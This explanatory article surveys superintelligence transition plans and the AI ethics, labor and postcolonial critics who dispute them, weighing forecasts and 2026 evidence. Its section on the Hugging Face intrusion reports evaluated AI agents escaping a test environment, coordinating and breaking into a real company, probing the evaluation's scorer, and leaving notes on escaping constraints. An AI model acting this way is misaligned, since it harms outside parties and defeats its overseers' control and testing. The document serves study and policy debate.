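# How AI ethics, labor and postcolonial scholars criticize plans for the transition to superintelligence

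## What are the transition plans, and who criticizes them?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A transition plan is a published proposal for how governments, companies or the world should act as AI approaches and passes human ability. AI companies, think tanks and safety researchers have published such plans since 2025. Scholars of AI ethics, labor advocates and writers on data colonialism have objected to some of these plans by name, and to the thinking behind such plans. Data colonialism is the thesis that taking data from human life continues the colonial taking of land and labor. The critics' common complaint is that the planners leave out the people whom the critics study or represent.

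The planners define superintelligence differently, and their definitions affect what they propose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drop the "nearly". OpenAI's definition, as quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, covers systems that can outperform "the smartest humans even when AI assists them", and the company says the transition is already underway. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) adds that such software does not currently exist. Because OpenAI believes the transition has begun, it can offer policies for this year's legislatures, whereas Scher and colleagues set a threshold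 that nobody has yet crossed and want governments to prevent anyone from crossing it.

### Six plans

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with labeled data. They want states to handle superintelligence much as they have handled nuclear weapons. A government that tried to gain sole control of it should expect rivals to disable the attempt, at first by spying and covertly tampering with the model's training, and as a last resort by attacking data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also recommend nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI models, chips or knowledge from spreading to more actors,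 and competitiveness, which covers domestic chip factories, military drones, laws for AI agents and ways of sharing the gains from automation.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in the same month. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They argue that such a loop could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and would confront governments with many hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorship, resources in space and the moral standing of digital minds. They recommend that people start preparing now, because governments will have to make some of these decisions before anyone can safely hand them to an AI. MacAskill, a philosopher, is also a leading advocate of longtermism, the view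 that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes a halt under a draft international agreement, which its *Summary* (2026) dates to November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would ban new training runs of that size, although people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict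 research that leads toward superintelligence, because better algorithms can make up for less computing power. The drafters admit that the agreement would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead in AI and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think it would open fewer than the present course does.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its paper on April 6, 2026. In the accompanying announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company calls its ideas "a starting point for discussion" and invites others to challenge them. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists them under two headings. Ideas for an open economy include a public wealth fund and a formal say for workers in how employers use AI. Ideas for a resilient society include audits of the most capable models, playbooks for containing a dangerous model that has leaked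 or begun to copy itself, and an international network of AI institutes. The company compares the coming shift with the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when American governments rewrote the social contract after industrialization, and argues that incremental policy changes will not be enough. It calls the twenty ideas early and exploratory and names none of them as its central recommendation.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, is a story offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. It has six authors, according to Axios' *First look*, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Rodriguez and Cox describe its central element as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal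 works. In the story, the two governments trace about 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips, move them into data centers that each side can inspect, and raise the permitted capability of AI in step. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human geniuses. They then put those systems, under guard, to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Meanwhile, a citizens' dividend, paid regularly to every citizen from the proceeds of AI, supports people who have lost their jobs.

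Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

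| Plan | Who would have to act | What would happen to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rival states, each able to sabotage the others | A standoff, then a slow project under the supervision of several states |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Governments and researchers, starting now | It may come soon, and institutions should be ready |
| Scher and colleagues | A coalition under the United States and China | A halt until it can be built safely, potentially for decades |
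| OpenAI | Governments, chiefly the American one, with companies | The transition continues, with new policies around it |
| AI Futures Project | The United States and China | It arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 |
| Amodei | AI companies, then states | Progress toward it goes at a coordinated pace |

Even Scher and colleagues, who propose a halt, want to postpone superintelligence only until researchers can solve the alignment problem. The planners also disagree with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. MIRI's researchers, writing eight months later, built their draft around verification. The Astral Codex Ten contributor considers a halt of many decades risky because he worries that a deal lasting that long will break. He notes that arms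 treaties lapse, and that a government that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips could train something dangerous in a little over a decade.

Because of these differences, a criticism of "the plans" as a group may fit only some of them. The charge that planners treat superintelligence as inevitable fits OpenAI, whose announcement opens with "As we move toward superintelligence", far better than it fits MIRI. The complaint that planners would leave the matter to Washington and Beijing applies to the draft agreement and to Plan A, but hardly at all to MacAskill and Moorhouse. The documents also differ in kind. Readers can fairly ask about each missing clause in a draft treaty, which has to provide for enforcement, but a company that offers twenty early ideas has promised less.

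### Who the critics are

AI ethics is research on the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. In a typical study, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared DAIR's research philosophy with a statement by MIRI and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to be unregulated. In their reading, MIRI's highest priority is survival and Andreessen's is growth. DAIR's researchers want marginalized communities to help shape technology, and believe people may refuse a harmful system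 even when engineers can build it.

Labor advocates include trade unions, associations of data workers and the sociologists who interview those workers. Data workers are paid to label, rate or moderate the material developers use to train and check AI systems. Researchers study these workers' wages, contracts and exposure to violent or sexual material, as well as the software employers use to assign and monitor their work. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators and labelers whose work had supported Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and decided to form a union.

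Writers on data colonialism take the term from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who developed it in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). These writers study the relation between people who supply data and those who profit from it. Other postcolonial scholars ask which countries provide the labor and raw materials for AI and which write the rules. A reader who takes this approach to a transition plan would ask who signs the agreement and who is subject to it without signing.

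These groups share members. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist of data work, has done part of her research at DAIR, an AI ethics institute. Some critics have also worked in the industry. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when they wrote *Decolonial AI* (2020) with Marie-Therese Png.

They also disagree with one another, as the responses to OpenAI's paper showed. On the day of its release, Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Two days later, Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, read the paper as promotion by a company that faced competitors and an upcoming stock-market listing. The blog Data Leverage, which covers the bargaining power people hold through the data they produce, treated the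 same proposals as sincere. It called the range of ideas "quite exciting" and singled out worker participation, the wealth fund and public input into alignment. Both writers care who controls AI, but they disagree about whether a company's proposal can be useful to the people it concerns.

Critics are more deeply divided over whether to reform AI or refuse parts of it. Oldenburg and Papyshev accuse critical scholarship of fatalism, the belief that harm is so deeply rooted in AI that regulation cannot help. Their own evidence weakens this charge, because they credit the same scholarship with informing the European Union's AI Act and describe DAIR's vision as one in which people can reshape AI or reject it. They also compare only one text from each of the three camps, and none of these texts is a transition plan. The MIRI text they chose, *The Problem*, describes a danger. Later in 2025, MIRI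 published a draft agreement that sets out a remedy.

### How AI ethics and alignment research came to be separate

The alignment community consists of researchers and funders whose main concern is that advanced AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace its ideas to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that AI could cause human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opened in 2000 under another name. Much of the community's funding came later from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Because the systems they studied did not exist, early researchers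 worked with thought experiments and mathematics, and they judged a problem by how bad its worst outcome might be.

AI ethics scholars first studied systems that courts, banks, employers and police forces had already bought. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labeled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists took up such cases, and in 2018 they began to meet at their own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They used court records, test results and interviews to study who was being harmed and who had the power to stop it.

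So the two groups studied AI with different evidence and different funders, and they seldom attended the same meetings. A public dispute deepened the division. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary powerful minds when it should have addressed the conduct of companies. They rejected its account of where the danger lay, but they did not object to regulation.

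The fields have always overlapped, though. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, propaganda and unemployment among the risks of AI before they turn to extinction, and they expect these risks to persuade people who do not fear misaligned AI to support a halt. Alignment researchers also helped develop a standard technique for making chatbots follow instructions, which depends on ratings from paid workers, and labor researchers interview some of those workers. The fields differ mostly in how they rank the risks. MIRI considers surveillance a disaster but ranks it second to extinction because humanity can probably survive it. Scholars of surveillance do not share that ranking, and may reasonably ask who decided on it.

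### How to tell a gap from a misreading

Three questions help to sort the criticisms: whether a criticism describes the plan's text accurately, whether its objection still holds if superintelligence is possible, and whether any omission it identifies matters for the plan's own aims.

A critic has misread a plan if they attribute to it something that isn't in the text, or deny something that is. Checking this requires the full text, because a summary may omit the disputed provision. A critic who wrote about talk of superintelligence in general has not misread a plan they never mentioned, even if someone else later uses the criticism against it.

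If a critic's claim about a plan's text is true, the criticism points to either a disagreement of premise or a gap in the plan. A disagreement of premise can be about facts or values. It is about facts when the claim troubles the critic only because he or she thinks superintelligence will never come, which reading the plan can't settle. It is about values when the critic faults planners for neglecting something they never set out to secure. A gap is something that matters by the plan's own aims but that the plan omits or leaves without a mechanism.

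This way of sorting favors planners over critics in one respect. It judges each omission against aims the planners chose, so a critic who rejects those aims can never establish a gap, however good the reasons. DAIR's defense of refusal will usually count as a disagreement of premise. A critic whose objection is classified this way may still be right, since the classification identifies only what sort of argument could settle the matter.

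Oldenburg and Papyshev complain that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark favor government of AI by experts and sideline democratic deliberation. The same complaint about *Superintelligence Strategy*, that it lets experts alone choose the values of AI, would be a misreading, because Hendrycks and colleagues propose a citizens' assembly whose votes developers would train AI to follow. A narrower, stronger objection is that their passage on the assembly names nobody to convene it and does not require companies to use its results. Unless another passage supplies the mechanism, this is a gap in the plan. A critic can share their aim of giving AI more representative values, accept that superintelligence is possible, and still raise this objection. Another critic might hold that no vote could make superintelligence acceptable because nobody should build it. That objection disputes the plan's premise,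 so more provisions for assemblies would not answer it.

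## If critics doubt that superintelligence is coming, do their objections still apply?

Some critics of the transition plans think superintelligence is impossible, some think it is decades away, and others think nobody should aim for it even if it is within reach. Both critics and supporters of the plans treat these positions as one, although they lead to different judgments of a plan. A critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible must think a treaty to prevent it is wasted effort. One who expects it in fifty years may object only to the treaty's timing and cost, while one who thinks it is a bad goal might welcome the treaty.

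### The claim that superintelligence is impossible or incoherent

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies. They say a chatbot strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and readers supply the understanding because people habitually look for a mind behind fluent language. On this account, making a text generator bigger does not give it understanding, and the investors who promise superintelligence have made the same mistake as the researchers who fear it.

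Timnit Gebru takes a similar position in an interview that Duran (2026) published as *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She says that when she tells reporters "magical machine gods don't exist", they ask how she knows, and she answers that she isn't the person they should be asking. Her point about the burden of proof is fair, since planners who want governments to trace chips or threaten data centers owe the public evidence. But the burden of proof only determines who has to argue first, not whether superintelligence is possible. Bender and Hanna's argument about understanding doesn't show that it is impossible either, because the planners define superintelligence by what a system can do, and a program can beat people at a task without understanding anything, as chess programs do.

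Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more cautious argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, especially across species, so animals, people and future machines can't be ranked on one. In their view, the danger depends on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have gained through tools while their brains have hardly changed. By that measure, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare a future AI with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the machine would be more intelligent.

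That last step is the weakest. OpenAI's definition of superintelligence also compares AI with people assisted by AI, so the idea is clear enough to test. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. Superintelligence would mean that the same was true of nearly all cognitive work. They predict that this won't happen, because speed is decisive in few real tasks, and because in fields such as political forecasting the best people are already close to the limit that chance places on accuracy. Their charge that the idea is incoherent therefore becomes a forecast, which evidence can count against.

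### The claim that it is possible but distant

The first of the four parts of *AI as Normal Technology* is about the speed of change. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting organizations to use those products, which is slow. Electric power did little to raise factory productivity for almost forty years because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each round of learning on real roads was safe before starting a larger one.

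None of this assumes that AI will stay weak. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that its capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They would rely on audits, monitoring and limits on access to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power, whereas alignment researchers concentrate on making powerful systems safe. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics" and expects AI to bring change on the scale of electricity over decades. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reads him as expecting something very like general AI within a few decades, and reasonably questions whether "normal" is the right word for that.

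The two have since made the claim more precise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they explain that slow adoption delays job losses but doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker does not need to reorganize a company before doing harm. In a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's plan is meant for such a discontinuity, and so is Plan A. The two sides therefore agree that a discontinuity would change the answer, but disagree about whether to prepare for one now.

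The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects six of their theses, including slow diffusion, strict speed limits on progress and the view that control can suffice without alignment. *AI is not normal technology*, a shorter objection posted on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. That seems right, because a slow start would give governments more time to prepare, but they would not learn from it what to prepare for.

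### The claim that it is a bad goal even if reachable

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a case that doesn't depend on any forecast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. The paper's sixteen authors, who include Eryk Salvaggio, the critic of OpenAI's industrial policy, describe six traps that pursuing this goal makes worse. One is that researchers use the term as if they agreed on it, though they define it differently because they value different things. A second is that a vague goal produces bad science, since no experiment can refute a laboratory's claim to be getting closer. A third is that value judgments can pass for technical standards, as in OpenAI's 2018 definition, which turned on "most economically valuable work" and so contained a judgment about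 what matters in life. A fourth is that a system that will supposedly do everything gives its developers an excuse to postpone deciding what it is for.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that people disagree in similar ways about what "superintelligence" means, and the planners do define it differently. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem by forbidding training runs above a fixed amount of computation. Inspectors can measure that amount without a definition of superintelligence, although a small, efficient model might stay under the limit.

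The argument is aimed at researchers, and companies may keep pursuing a goal that university researchers give up. A planner could agree that all six traps are real and still need a policy for those firms. MIRI's researchers, who want nobody to build superintelligence for now, would in practice be closer to these critics than to OpenAI, though for a different reason. The dispute over whether the goal is worth having is about values, and no measurement of AI progress can settle it, so the evidence from 2026 can test only the other two doubts.

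### What the evidence of 2026 shows

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put that length at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It estimated that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had estimated at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

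These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI methods have reached a plateau, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence. A model that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress this gap between capability and reliability. METR's tasks also come mostly from software and related work, where scoring is easy, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles what professionals do. Finally, METR measures tasks by the hours they take skilled humans, so its scale can show that a model can do longer human jobs but can't measure work beyond the ability of the best people.

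Persuasion is a more direct test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, because people often give to charity willingly and so may not be acting against their own interest, a caveat Narayanan and Kapoor had raised about an earlier experiment. But the result does seem to weaken the reason for the prediction, because AI should not have beaten trained persuaders so easily if they were already near the limit of what anyone can do.

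El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claimed more broadly that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction. He was answering the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, and a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Both are warnings by people associated with two of the plans, but neither is a transition plan. His claim about self-improvement now needs qualifying. Anthropic said in September 2026, based on ratings by its own models, that its Claude model had led 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had posed the questions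 rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter reported in August that agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". Developers have automated much of the labor in AI research but have not shown that they can do without people to judge the results.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, bears on El Louadi's claim about misalignment. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, two of the company's most capable models broke out of the testing environment. According to Reuters, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the escape began on July 9 and the attack on July 11. Hugging Face detected the break-in and, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, suspected an AI agent acting on its own. OpenAI confirmed this on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's public report. The Foundation for American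 Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts that the agents had communicated through message boards, and that one suggested looking for the answer online because they were stuck. METR, which investigated the episode, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

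Commentators drew different lessons. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* presents the intrusion as a warning of a loss of control that could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The Foundation for American Innovation's title borrows sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the failures that complex, tightly connected systems eventually produce. Security specialists mostly blamed people. WeLiveSecurity (2026), a blog by the security company ESET, reported that the attack had not happened at lightning speed and called it a human failure to control the agents. Recorded Future titled its piece *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. These readings are compatible because a company can contain its agents badly and those agents can also do things nobody asked them to do.

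After July, critics can no longer plausibly call misaligned behavior by capable agents purely hypothetical. The episode also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expected that a system that takes its instructions too literally would fail in low-stakes trials long before anyone gave it serious responsibility. These agents did fail in a trial, but during it they broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. However, Hugging Face found the intruder without help from OpenAI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main defenses should lie outside the model.

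The intrusion establishes little about superintelligence. Human hackers also break into companies, and cheating on a test does not show that an agent wants power. Reuters also described notes in which an agent explained how to get free of OpenAI's constraints, but could not link them to the July attack. Outsiders still depend on OpenAI for much of what they know about the case. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the company should share "far more details" so that others can learn from it (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*).

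Forecasts vary too widely to favor either side. Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028* reports that Altman said in February 2026 that early superintelligence might be a couple of years away. In July, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. The median expert thought general AI was 80 percent likely to arrive before 2100, and the median date, assuming it does, was 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute suspects that its median expert underestimates progress.

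Apart from Altman's, these are dates for general AI, and superintelligence might follow quickly or slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such numbers because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to work from. That objection applies as much to treating the chance of superintelligence by 2030 as negligible as it does to putting it at 10 percent. A government has to choose a policy whose results would be acceptable even if its guess turned out wrong.

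### Which costs follow if the doubters are right, or wrong

The table sets out the costs that critics predict, or would have to accept, in each case.

| | The plan is in force | No plan is in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence arrives soon** | A few governments and companies control it. People outside the agreement have no vote, and displaced workers live on whatever the planners grant them. | Companies decide alone and keep the gains. Freely available models, which some critics favor, may make superintelligence harder to control. |
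| **It arrives late or never** | Fewer firms compete, many products share the same weak points, states police research, and the public loses useful AI. | Inequality, surveillance, discrimination and job losses continue, much as after earlier technologies. |

Narayanan and Kapoor focus most on policies that could help if superintelligence is coming but would do harm if AI is a normal technology. They accept that nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI abilities scarce, might help to contain a superintelligence and could even be necessary. If AI is normal, however, nonproliferation would concentrate the market in a few firms and leave many products dependent on the same models. One flaw would then expose them all, as worms once spread through computers that all ran Windows. In their 2026 essay, they add that enforcement would have to grow. A government would need to restrict models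 with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and then license new releases. They recall that American officials once put export controls on encryption software and proposed a back door for the state. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

How far the objections still apply depends on the plan. The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would stop ordinary new models from the first day, even if superintelligence were a century away. Plan A's final ceiling, at the level of the best human geniuses, wouldn't hold back any research if AI never came near it, but the two governments would still have traced and moved most of the world's chips. In the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a state could sabotage a rival's data center to stop a project that would never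 have succeeded. OpenAI's wealth fund and its formal say for workers would do much the same good or harm whether or not superintelligence comes.

The Plan A contributor who writes Astral Codex Ten wrote that if AI brings only a few innovations in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". That overlooks the harm the plan could do if superintelligence doesn't arrive. One reader objected that a halt ten years earlier would have prevented AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, although another answered that a ban could spare such narrow systems. Others worried about the police powers needed to hunt for illegal data centers. One reader wanted the plan to include more on what to do if self-improvement stalls. A plan that asks for emergency powers needs a way to end them, to meet its own aims as well as its critics'.

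As a compromise, a self-described skeptic in the same discussion offered to support some international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 percent or unemployment above 20 percent, or produced a security threat far worse than any so far. These conditions would spare the world most of the downsides in the lower left. But in a rapid intelligence explosion, the economic figures might arrive after the important decisions had been made. A useful trigger would have to come earlier, perhaps from measurements of how much AI research is done without people.

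If superintelligence were coming within a few years, Bender and Hanna's claim that the prospect rests on a mistake about text generators would be wrong, and El Louadi's case for ranking it below every observable harm would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nonproliferation does more harm than good would be much weaker, since they make it for a world without superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about enforcement would still apply if superintelligence were coming. In 2026 they argued that nuclear nonproliferation worked, to the extent it did, because weapons need enriched uranium. They said AI has no such bottleneck, because the methods are public and open models trail the best closed ones by months. MIRI's researchers and Plan A argue that advanced chips can serve as the bottleneck. The lag of a few months comes from a period when everyone was free to train models, so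 it is limited evidence of how quickly rivals would catch up if large training runs were illegal for all of them. Falling training costs would still make such a ban harder to maintain, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, and Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms for that reason.

Objections about who bears the burdens and who decides do not depend on when superintelligence arrives. A data worker can fully accept the AI Futures Project's forecast and still ask why two governments should decide the future of people in Nairobi. That question becomes more pressing if the planners are right, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many of the coming decisions to be hard to reverse. Doubts about superintelligence also do not weaken the case for laws against present harms. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case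 against drastic measures does not extend to laws on deepfakes, labor displacement or the environmental effects of AI already in use.

### Critics who are not deniers

Advocates of preparing for superintelligence sometimes make the opposite mistake and assume that every critic fails to recognize that AI works. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who wrote none of the six plans, provides the clearest example in *The Three AI Pills*. He writes that "Sincere disagreements about AI are usually disagreements about future AI capabilities." He sorts people by whether they accept what AI can do now, that it will do much more, and that it will do nearly everything better than people within their lifetimes. He calls two of the four resulting positions reasonable and counts talk of "stochastic parrots" among the unreasonable ones.

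He is right that some critics rely on old failures and have not looked at recent systems. Claims about capability go out of date within months, and a scholar who repeats one from 2023 should be corrected. But Narayanan and Kapoor build and test AI agents themselves, and they accept that capabilities will keep growing. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts they dispute, has debated them repeatedly and thanks them for "putting so much effort into engaging with us". The security specialists who blame OpenAI for letting its agents break into Hugging Face are not in denial either, since they accept that the break-in happened. And a scale of belief in future capabilities does not capture the objections of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who reject the goal itself, or the concerns of a union organizer who expects superintelligence by 2030 and wants to know who will own it.

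## Does planning for superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

AI ethics scholars' most frequent complaint about planning for superintelligence is probably the distraction claim, which is that governments, funders and journalists spend too much time on superintelligence at the expense of present harms. Employers, police forces and welfare offices already use AI to make decisions about people, and critics fear that every hearing or grant devoted to a future machine leaves less attention and money for those people. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can still make this objection.

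### Where the claim comes from

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in Nature in 2016 that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. This criticism became widely known through the dispute over the 2023 pause letter. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), Bender, Gebru and their co-authors called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse. They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products generate.

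They slightly overstated their criticism when they wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. They also endorsed its call for watermarks and similar ways to tell real media from synthetic, which is a remedy for one of them. The letter also predates all six transition plans, so even accurate criticism of it doesn't show what the plans contain.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay by James O'Sullivan in the magazine Noema, makes the most sweeping version of the claim. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that debate about extinction hides Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their route and pace, and moderators who watch recordings of child abuse for low pay. He says it also makes ordinary reforms look pointless: "Why reorganize the workplace when work itself might soon be obsolete?" He criticizes Altman,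 Elon Musk, Bostrom and superintelligence talk in general, but names none of the six plans.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin that investigates automated decisions, had published a more measured version of this argument three months earlier. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and reject only an exclusive focus on general AI. They grant that research on future systems and work on present accountability could in theory help each other, but think this is no longer true once people treat extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now, as some longtermists do.

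Loi and colleagues address a specific plan, MacAskill and Moorhouse's, but misread it on one point. They quote its mention of the "tempting plan" of aligning a superintelligence and then relying on it to solve other problems as an example of optimism about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this tempting plan to qualify it, arguing that some challenges will arrive before a superintelligence can help. Loi and colleagues quote that argument separately, as an example of pessimism.

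*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that the distraction claim depends on two steps. First, talk of extinction would have to cause some combination of four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion toward future risks, and politicians writing bills about future systems. Second, these effects would have to come at the expense of work on present harms. The paper finds both steps largely unsupported. For example, investment rose alongside fear of extinction, but the success of ChatGPT explains both. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he may have an interest in the conclusion.

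They concede that some distraction is possible. A regulator worried about bias might order a developer to clean its training data, while one worried about losing control of AI might consider that useless. Some of their evidence is also out of date. In 2024, they found little sign that companies framed public debate around future systems, but in a 2026 paper, as Fortune summarized it, OpenAI asks the world to rethink everything from taxes to the length of the workday because of superintelligence.

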